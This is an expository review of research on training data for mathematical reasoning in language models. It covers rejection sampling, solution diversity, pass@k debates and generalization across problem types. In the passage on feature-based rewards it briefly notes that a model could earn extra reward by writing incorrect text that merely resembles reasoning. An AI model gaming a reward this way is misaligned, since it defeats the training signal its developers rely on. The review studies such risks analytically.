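*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* offers a different rewriting that needs the same knowledge. It hides one of the numbers in the question, states the answer and asks for the missing number. For example, if Tim buys 3 dozen eggs at 50 cents each, he pays 18 dollars, and the rewritten question gives the 18 dollars and asks for the price of an egg. Rewriting the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had never solved in this way raised its average over the five tests to 36.9%, against 31.9% for the same problems in their original form. That is about as good as training on the full MATH set. (The paper's own comparison lists the untrained model's scores as those of the original hard problems, so the 31.9% comes from its more detailed results.)

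### Hints, subproblems and easier problems first

Other methods give the model part of the solution or prepare it with easier work, and they ask more of the annotator.

| Method | What the model might see for the AIME problem | What the annotator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Choices or a partly hidden answer | The question with four options | The answer |
| Missing number | The question with one number hidden, and the answer 110 | The answer |
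| Partial solution | "The prime is 17, and the remainders 2, 8, 9 and 15 work" | The start of a correct solution |
| Subproblems | "Find the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n" | How to divide the problem, and the answer to each piece |
| Easy to hard | "Find the smallest m for which 25 divides m² + 1", then the original | Answers at every level, and which problems are easier |

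**Partial solutions.** A group of attempts that all start from the right prime and remainders is much more likely to contain a success. Chen and colleagues describe a method called POPE, which takes the opening steps from a stronger model. For problems at the limit of what anyone can solve, a stronger model may not exist. The hints in the table of results come from the model being trained, which writes an explanation of the known answer and turns it into a general cue or a few opening steps. The annotator then only has to supply the answer. However, a model that can't solve a problem often can't explain the answer either, and the gains on hard problems were small.

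For their fine-tuning experiments, He and colleagues took subproblems from complete correct solutions, which an annotator who cannot solve the problem doesn't have. According to Chen and colleagues, Sundaram and colleagues instead train a second model to write practice questions with answers, and reward it when the first model improves. Judging improvement on the hard problems presumably still requires their answers. Chen and colleagues report that this method and the self-written hints made 1% to 4% of the hard problems solvable. They compare this with their own 18.9%, but that figure comes from supervised fine-tuning and was measured on the training questions themselves.

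**Easier problems first.** *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured how training effort grows with the number of reasoning steps a problem requires, using three runs at each depth. Effort follows a power law, with an exponent of 1.33 when training moves from shallow problems to deep ones, 1.70 when it mixes all depths evenly and 2.36 when it uses only the difficult ones. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the effort by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1 respectively. Training only on difficult problems also gave the most variable results. Shallow problems probably help because they produce mixed groups from the start and teach the model to write the long solutions that deeper problems need.

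Training only on easy problems is not enough to prepare a model for harder ones. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained only on easy counting tasks failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mix of difficulties did about equally well at each level. On graph tasks, neither kind of training generalized to medium or hard problems, partly because the models ran out of tokens.

The remaining option is to reward failed attempts for something other than the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* breaks the model's internal activity into features and identifies those that tend to accompany words typical of reasoning. It gives higher rewards to attempts that activate these features, but only when all attempts in a group would otherwise have the same reward. Combined with a related change to how strongly each token counts, this averaged 38.4%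 on the five tests, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full set. Two AIME questions and three from the American Mathematics Competitions account for more than the whole gain, so the other results were worse on balance. The extra reward doesn't require an annotator to provide an answer, but a model could also earn it by writing incorrect text that resembles reasoning.

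## Several different solutions to the same problem

A training set can include one solution to each problem or dozens, which may use the same method or different ones. People rarely write dozens of solutions to one problem, so developers usually have a model attempt each problem many times and keep the attempts that reach the reference answer, a method called rejection sampling. They then use the kept attempts for supervised fine-tuning.

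### Why hard problems drop out

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of keeping at least one of four attempts is pass@4, and the average number kept is 4p.

| Solve rate | Chance of keeping at least one of 4 attempts | Average number kept | Attempts needed for 40 correct ones, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 67 |
| 25% | 68.4% | 1 | 160 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 0.2 | 800 |
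| 1% | 3.9% | 0.04 | 4,000 |

A problem with a 60% solve rate yields about twelve times as many correct solutions as one with a 5% solve rate from the same number of attempts. It also has about twelve times as much influence on the model, because supervised fine-tuning weights every solution equally. Sampling more makes hard problems more likely to have at least one correct solution, but it doesn't change this ratio. With 100 attempts, the problem with a 5% solve rate has a 99.4% chance of at least one.

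*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias toward easy problems in MetaMath, the collection of ChatGPT solutions that Sun and colleagues also used. Level 5, the hardest level, has the most problems in the MATH training set. But MetaMath's rejection sampling produced no new solution for 51.1% of level 5 problems, and they accounted for only 10.5% of all the solutions.

Faulty reasoning is probably also more common among the solutions kept for hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at any problem reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If another 60% reach it by sound reasoning, as might happen on an easy problem, fewer than 2% of the kept solutions are faulty. If only 1% reach it by sound reasoning, as might happen on a hard one, half of the kept solutions are faulty.

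### More tries for the hard problems

Tong and colleagues corrected the bias by continuing to sample until each problem reached a target number of correct solutions. In one version, the target was 40 for every problem. In the other, it rose with the share of failed attempts, up to 192 for the hardest problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model generated all the solutions. They compared both versions with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples for each method. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

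| Fine-tuned model | Same number of attempts per problem | Same number of correct solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Most of the gain came from giving every problem the same number of solutions. The two stronger models gained only about a point, and Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from these problems in their earlier training on mathematics.

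When the training set was small, making sure each easy problem had one extra, model-written solution raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. Doing the same for hard problems did little for accuracy on MATH.

The method uses a lot of computing time, as the last column of the first table suggests. The final data sets took about 150 million attempts, or 160 days on one Nvidia A100 processor. Some of this time goes to problems with wrong reference answers, where the program rejects every correct attempt and keeps sampling up to its limit, saving only attempts that reach the wrong answer.

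Rejection sampling also discards every failed attempt. Guha and colleagues found that this filter adds little when the teacher is strong. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) join selected wrong attempts to a correct one, with a prompt to reflect in between, so the model sees a mistake and then a recovery. They make the examples longer for problems on which the teacher's errors are frequent and varied. They report better results than with ordinary rejection sampling, especially on hard problems.

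### Distinct solutions and repeated ones

Many of the solutions a model writes to one problem are near copies of each other. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models on GSM8K's human solutions and then sampled 100 attempts per training question from each model. They removed attempts with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. They then trained a new model on the human solutions and the kept attempts.

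| | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts per question, out of 100 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |
| Accuracy, human solutions only | 35.9% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy with the model's own solutions added | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy with solutions pooled from five models | 49.1% | 51.4% | 57.9% |

The 7B model's count of distinct solutions was already 1.17 after a single attempt, so the count must include the human solution. The largest model therefore found fewer than two new solutions per question in 100 attempts. Yuan and colleagues think this model had memorised the human solutions. It was the only model in the table that gained nothing from its own attempts.

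Training on only the distinct correct solutions gave about the same accuracy as training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, and did better for three of four models.

Pooling solutions from five models raised the number of distinct solutions to 13.65 per question and gave the best results in the table, though it didn't help a 65B model. Unique solutions from each of the four smaller models made up about 15% of the pool, compared with 6.5% for the 33B model. When Yuan and colleagues left out the 33B model's solutions, accuracy barely changed. Because pooling increased both the number and variety of solutions, the experiment can't show that variety caused the gain.

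### Many attempts by a weak model or a few by a strong one

An annotator with a fixed computing budget can buy more attempts from a small model than from a large one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared the two options. The cost of an attempt is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so ten attempts by Gemma2-27B, a Google model, cost about as much as 30 by Gemma2-9B. They compared the resulting data on three measures:

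- Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is pass@k. (Elsewhere in this text, coverage refers to solution methods or problem types.)
- Diversity is the average number of unique correct solutions per problem.
- The false positive rate is the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

On MATH, the small model's 30 attempts solved 6% more problems than the large model's 10 and produced 125% more unique solutions. In a manual check of 50 solutions from each model, the small model's false positive rate was 7% higher.

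Training on the small model's solutions gave better results for all three students, with relative gains of 2% to 5.8%. A relative gain of 4% would raise a score of 50% to 52%. Gemma2-27B, one of the students, learned more from the small model's solutions than from its own. The students trained on the small model's data did not make more reasoning errors in solutions with right answers, even though their training data had a higher false positive rate.

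The gap was larger with Google's Gemini models. Bansal and colleagues generated 35 solutions per problem with the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the price of one from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once, and Pro solved 61.1%. Student models trained on Flash's solutions scored 10.9% to 31.6% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on Pro's. The comparison favours Flash, since Pro had only one chance at each problem.

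These results depend on having reference answers. Without them, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong answers, and the large model's data gave slightly better students. Filtering with a language model judge reduced the share of wrong answers to about 25%, but the large model's data still gave better students. Flash's data still gave better students than Pro's without reference answers. Without any filtering, however, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of bad solutions, although the share of bad solutions should be the same in both sets.

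### Measuring variety

Measures of variety often count differences that don't matter for learning. Yuan and colleagues' equation lists treat 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as two solutions. On the AIME problem about m⁴ + 1, a solution that extends the remainders in the order 2, 8, 9, 15 and one that extends them in reverse would count as different. Two solutions with the same equations but different explanations would count as one.

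Bansal and colleagues' measure seems close to a plain count of correct attempts. If at least 65% of the small model's attempts were wrong, then at most 10.5 of the 30 attempts per problem were correct on average. Yet the average number of unique solutions was 11, so nearly every correct attempt must have counted as unique.

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that other researchers use edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Rewording a solution can produce a large edit distance without changing the method. None of the measures shows whether the reasoning is sound, and most of the varied solutions that Rahman and colleagues collected from Llama were unfaithful.

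### Separating variety from quantity

Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the two benefits of repeated sampling, which are solving more problems and having more solutions to each. They trained students on three sets from Gemma2-9B:

| Training set | Share of problems solved | Solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 27% | at most 1 |
| 30 attempts, one correct solution kept | 43% | 1 |
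| 30 attempts, all correct solutions kept | 43% | 11 |

Students trained on each set did better than those trained on the set above it. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share solved with 30 attempts as 70.7%, which is hard to reconcile with 43%.) The last two sets cover the same problems, but the third has eleven times as many solutions, so both quantity and variety increase. Bansal and colleagues say they trained for a fixed number of steps. If they did so here, both groups of students saw the same amount of text, and the only difference was whether they saw one solution repeatedly or different ones, which would make the comparison better evidence for variety.

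Their test on programming is less favourable. With the larger budget, the 9B and 27B models solved similar shares of the basic Python tasks in MBPP, and the 9B model's programs were more varied. They were better training data for the 9B student but worse for a separate 7B student. There were only 324 training tasks, so neither difference is strong evidence.

In a 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the form of the questions instead of the solutions. Rewriting hard problems in a single format did not improve results on other test sets, but mixing multiple-choice and partly hidden answers did. This is weak evidence about solution methods, since a model can use the same method on every version of a problem.

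A direct test would keep the problems and the number of solutions fixed and vary only the number of methods. For example, one set could contain eight solutions to each problem by a single method, and the other two solutions by each of four methods. Someone would have to sort the solutions by method, which takes more understanding than comparing final answers.

### Reinforcement learning on one attempt and on many

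In reinforcement learning, a model learns from solutions it generates itself, so their variety depends on what it already tends to write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training makes a model more reliable but does not extend the range of problems it can solve. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH.

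With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models on every test. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

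Both changes can happen at once, as an invented example with two problems shows:

| | Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder problem | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 45% | 99.7% | 50% |

The solve rates on Minerva changed in a similar way. After training, more problems had a solve rate near 100%, more had a rate of zero, and fewer had rates such as 10% or 20%. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

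Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the range of methods narrows somewhat, because the correct method that is most likely at the start gradually crowds out the others, and training cannot create a method with a starting probability of zero.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in geometry questions with pictures. Programming is a useful check because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Changing the algorithm made little difference. For six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's output more random at test time, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a drift penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

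Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions scored well above the base model at every k. DeepSeek objected that written solutions cap what a model can learn, but Yue and colleagues' evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also has a cap, set by the methods the model starts with.

### Objections to the pass@k evidence

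Given enough attempts, a model can solve a problem by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 problems had at least one sound solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, 5 of the base model's 6 problems did, leaving out one unclear case, as did 4 of the trained model's 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, but the AIME sample is too small to show that one model can solve a wider range of problems than the other.

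**Whether the base model would have written the same solutions.** Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their evidence is perplexity, which for a solution of T tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T},$$

where p_t is the probability that the base model assigns to the t-th token, given the problem and the tokens before it. Lower values mean that the base model finds the text more likely. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity. But the researchers tested only two problems, and an average over many tokens can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 1%, while the trained model gives them 90%. If the other tokens are equally likely under both models, the perplexities differ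 by less than 5%, yet the base model is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less likely to write the whole solution.

**The choice of training problems.** The models with narrower ranges had mostly trained on school-level problems, many of which they could probably solve already. Other training has widened the range. Chen and colleagues report that training on their rewritten problems raised pass@k above both the base model and ordinary GRPO. Zhu and Kang found that training on correct answers gave a pass@k 4.6 to 16.6 points above every alternative they tried, including the untrained model, whereas training on wrong answers lowered it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a reply to Yue and colleagues, attributes its gains to ordering training problems by difficulty. These results do not necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, because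 the base models in their study often took the lead only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A study that stops at a smaller k could miss the point where the base model overtakes the trained one.

Chen and colleagues point out that even an untrained network would solve every problem if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. They think the useful question is what a model can do within a limited number of attempts. The base model's wider range at k = 256 is valuable only if something can pick out the right attempt, so it could be worth having for problems with a reliable checker. When nobody knows the answer, a model that is right 40% of the time is more useful than one that is right once in 256 attempts.

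The distinction also matters for rejection sampling, which uses the reference answer to select solutions. If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model may be a better source of solutions to hard problems than its trained version, provided there is enough compute for hundreds of attempts at each problem.

### What an annotator with one method leaves out

The worked solution to the AIME problem extends each of the four remainders, 2, 8, 9 and 15, from 17 to 289. A shorter method extends only the 2, which gives 155. Since 155⁴ equals −1 modulo 289, the fourth power of 155³ is (−1)³, which is also −1. The remainder of 155³ is 110, so 110 is a second candidate. Subtracting 155 and 110 from 289 gives the worked solution's other two candidates, 134 and 179.

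The choice of method hardly matters for this problem, where the exponent is 4, but it matters more when the exponent is 16. The smallest prime whose square can divide n¹⁶ + 1 is 97, and 16 remainders work modulo 97. An annotator who extends each one to modulo 97² separately, with a 10% chance of error each time, gets all 16 right only 18.5% of the time, compared with 66% for four remainders. The shorter method still needs only one extension, followed by multiplications.

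An annotator who knows only the longer method would therefore write good solutions to the original problem but mostly wrong ones to the harder version. A model trained on those solutions might never see the idea that makes the harder version manageable. More solutions by the same annotator wouldn't help, just as repeated solutions added almost nothing in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

The annotator can still collect solutions that use methods they don't know. Rejection sampling needs only the final answer to check a solution, and models trained differently tend to find different solutions, as the five Llama models did. An annotator who then removes the unfamiliar solutions would lose much of this benefit.

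## The range of problem types in the training set

An annotator may be unable to write some types of problems, which narrows the range of types in the training set. How well a model handles a missing type depends on how that type differs from the ones it was trained on.

### Three ways to go beyond the training set

Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA* (2025), distinguish three kinds of difference, which they adapt from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. OMEGA is a set of mathematics problems that programs generate from 40 templates. It includes problems like these:

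| What is new in the test problem | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| More steps of the same kind | The greatest common divisor of 1,290 and 64,715 | The same for numbers of 25 to 30 digits |
| A new combination of known skills | The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial | The greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
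| A method never shown | Count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that use three letters, each at most n − 1 times |

The first training problem takes two divisions. Dividing 64,715 by 1,290 leaves 215, which divides 1,290 exactly, so the greatest common divisor is 215. Longer numbers need dozens of divisions, but the method is the same.

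In the second row, the solver factorises the polynomials into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), then takes the common factor, x² + 1, as with whole numbers.

In the third row, the training problem has six possible combinations of letter counts, which together give 130 words. Solving the test problem the same way requires adding up 228 combinations when n is 20. The better method counts all 3ⁿ words and subtracts the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

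### Reinforcement learning on each kind

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. To test whether it could solve problems that take more steps, they trained it on the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The average gains in the first row of this table come from Dziri (2025), a summary also called *OMEGA*, and the other figures come from the paper.

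| Setting | Gain on the trained types, in points | Gain beyond them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, average | 38 | 19 |
| More steps, geometry | 31 | 8 |
| New combinations | 56 for one skill, 10 for another | Usually under 6 |
| New method, matrix rank | 56 | −30 |

Transfer to longer problems was limited. On the hardest common-divisor problems, accuracy was 3% whether the model trained on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4. Adding problems just below the test level did not help, perhaps because the model seldom earned a reward on them.

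The evidence on combinations is weaker than it looks. The skill that gained 10 points, counting patterns in words, reached only 16% accuracy, and the other, rotating polygons, reached 69%. If a test problem requires both skills and success on one is independent of success on the other, the model would solve only about 11% of these problems even if it combined the skills perfectly. The paper also reports gains of 7.5 to 15 points for its original pairs of skills, which is hard to reconcile with "under 6".

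On problems that needed a new method, accuracy after training was often 0%. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method there, on variants simple enough for that method to work. On matrix rank, the model solved 70% of the new-method problems before training and 40% afterwards, so training on the familiar method seems to have displaced a better one. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences between settings mean little.

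### Putting the unfamiliar type into training

OMEGA's training sets contained no problem that required the new method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as OMEGA, used programming puzzles to test what happens when the training set does include such problems. In one type of puzzle, the model writes a program for a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model had seen it in pretraining.

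Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward taught it nothing. Sun, Cao and colleagues then trained it on 742 puzzles in two phases:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. This gave the model a signal, but it soon levelled off with fewer than 1% of the programs passing every test.
2. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped, and it ended close to 100%.

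The first phase probably worked because it made full solutions just common enough for GRPO to find and reinforce them. The annotator needed to supply only puzzles and tests, not solutions. The result also shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what the starting model could reach in 128 attempts, at least on a narrow type of problem with partial credit.

The same project tested transfer with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Training covered rotating containers and rotating objects separately, and one test had both rotate at once. Sun, Cao and colleagues report solid gains on problems that recombine trained skills, but persistent failure on problems that need a different approach, such as finding a special starting position that makes the motion repeat. Combining skills worked better here than in OMEGA, perhaps because adding a second rotation to a simulation is easier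 than merging two mathematical methods.

### What pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning each add

Researchers don't know which problem types appeared in an ordinary model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems.

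Each problem starts as a graph of quantities and the arithmetic that connects them. Depth is the number of operations needed to solve the problem. If a zoo has 4 lions and 2 more elephants than lions, finding the total number of lions and elephants takes two operations, 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 + 6 = 10. To vary breadth, the program keeps the same kinds of graph but changes the story, for example from animals in a zoo to schools in a city. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so lucky guesses do not inflate pass@k.

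Pre-training covered problems with a depth of 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four depth ranges. On problems at depths seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues described earlier. On deeper problems, training on 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The starting model could solve some problems in this range, but not reliably. It learned little from training on 17 to 20 operations because it almost never solved those problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that the dispute over whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities comes partly from testing at different depths.

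One experiment tested breadth by giving the model one story at every depth from 2 to 20 operations and a second story only rarely. The table shows the model's results on the second story.

| Second story in pre-training | Second story in reinforcement learning | Result on the second story |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% with two operations only | 50% | Strong transfer, up to 20 operations |
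| 1% with two operations only | 0% to 1% | Minimal transfer |
| 1% with two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% at every depth | None | Substantial transfer |

A few simple examples were enough for reinforcement learning to extend the model's skill to the second story, provided that some of the reinforcement learning problems also used that story. But 1% of pre-training is 100 million tokens, far more than an annotator could write by hand. The setup in the last row needed a tenth as much text, but it included problems of up to 20 operations, which a limited annotator might not be able to solve.

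Mid-training comes between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and continues ordinary next-token training on a narrower set of texts. Here it used worked solutions, mostly to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same amount of compute, mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that depth. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using 80% of the compute for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1, and a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. With more compute, however, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128 on these problems. Mid-training also takes more annotation work, because it needs full solutions.

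The study's main weakness is that a new story changes only the nouns in a problem. Real problem types also differ in the methods they require, and the study did not test whether 1% exposure would be enough to learn a new method. The models were also tiny and were trained only on these problems.

### The same problem in words, graphs and code

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, studied a larger change of form outside mathematics, using planning problems such as finding the shortest time to mow a lawn. Taking out the mower takes 5 minutes, after which checking the petrol (5 minutes) and checking the parts (15 minutes) can happen at the same time. Starting the mower then takes 5 minutes and mowing takes 60. The shortest time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

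The researchers wrote each problem in words, as a graph that lists which step leads to which, and as a Python function with its inputs. They trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on 1,364 problems in one of these forms and tested them on 225 problems in all three. They tried three kinds of supervised fine-tuning as well as GRPO.

Training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same form, for every method except fine-tuning on answers alone. Transfer between forms was close to zero or negative in most cases, and bigger models did no better. After training only on graphs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model added up all the durations when given a problem in words, which would produce 90 on the lawn problem.

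Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. After training on problems written as code, the small Qwen model scored 58.5% on problems in code but only 24.0% on problems in words, compared with 40.5% on problems in words after training on words.

They then trained the small model on graphs for 40 steps and on words for another 40. The table gives accuracy on planning problems in words.

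| Training with GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 steps on words | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on words | 78.2% |
| 40 steps on words, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, 40 steps on words | 69.8% |

With the two-stage order, the small model solved 19 more of the 225 problems, a gain Lin and colleagues found statistically significant. It then matched GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained only four problems on the same test, but its gain was much larger, at 13.8 points, on versions in African American English.

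The first stage must be one the model learns quickly. Starting with code lowered accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 53.8% for 40 steps on words alone. The order of the stages made almost no difference in supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, where every version scored about 24%.

The zoo and school problems state their dependencies in much the same way, but finding dependencies in a paragraph is a different skill from reading them off a list. That difference would explain why Lin and colleagues' results seem at odds with the easy transfer between stories in Zhang and colleagues' last row. In both studies, it was safer to include some training problems in the form the model would be given.

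### Problem types the annotator cannot write

Annotators can sometimes write a program to solve a type of problem they can't solve themselves. OMEGA's programs find answers by searching a grid, listing every possibility or counting shapes in an image.

One of its templates is close to the AIME question about m⁴ + 1. It asks for the smallest prime whose fourth power divides n³ + 2 for some n, and then for the smallest such n. A program can solve the AIME question by testing, for each prime p in turn, every number up to p². It rules out the primes below 17 in 377 tests and finds the answer, 110, after 110 more. The version with exponent 16 takes fewer than 66,000 tests, which a computer can easily run. An annotator who would fail both questions could therefore produce thousands of similar ones with reliable answers.

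Sun, Cao and colleagues use other sources of answers in programming:

- **Simulation.** A physics program computes where the bouncing ball should be at a given moment.
- **Execution.** A language model drafts database queries, and a program runs them to obtain the correct results. A language model then rewrites each question from its query, so that the two match.
- **Brute force.** A language model rewords existing competition problems. A slow program that tries every possibility must still pass all the tests, which shows that the rewording has not changed the problem.

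The brute-force method still needs an expert to describe how to solve the original problems, while the other two need someone who understands the simulator or the database.

A program that generates problems can also check the steps in a model's solution. Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, which raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on their deepest problems. In programming, the share of tests passed gives similar partial credit when the model never solves a problem completely.

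An annotator who has a set of easy problems can broaden the training set by translating them into other forms. A planning problem has the same answer whether it is expressed in words or as a graph, so the second version needs no new label. If the model learns the graph version faster, the annotator can put it first in training.

These methods work only where a program can compute the answer or test an attempt, so they don't supply medical judgements or proofs in ordinary language. Templates also cover only the problem types that someone has thought of. For other types, the annotator can look for outside collections with trusted answers.

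It is less clear how an annotator with only a few dozen problems should choose them, because none of these studies varied the number of methods while keeping the training set the same size. Training on a set as small as the eight problems that improved Qwen probably draws out abilities the model already has, so the mix of problem types may matter little until the model needs a method it lacks.
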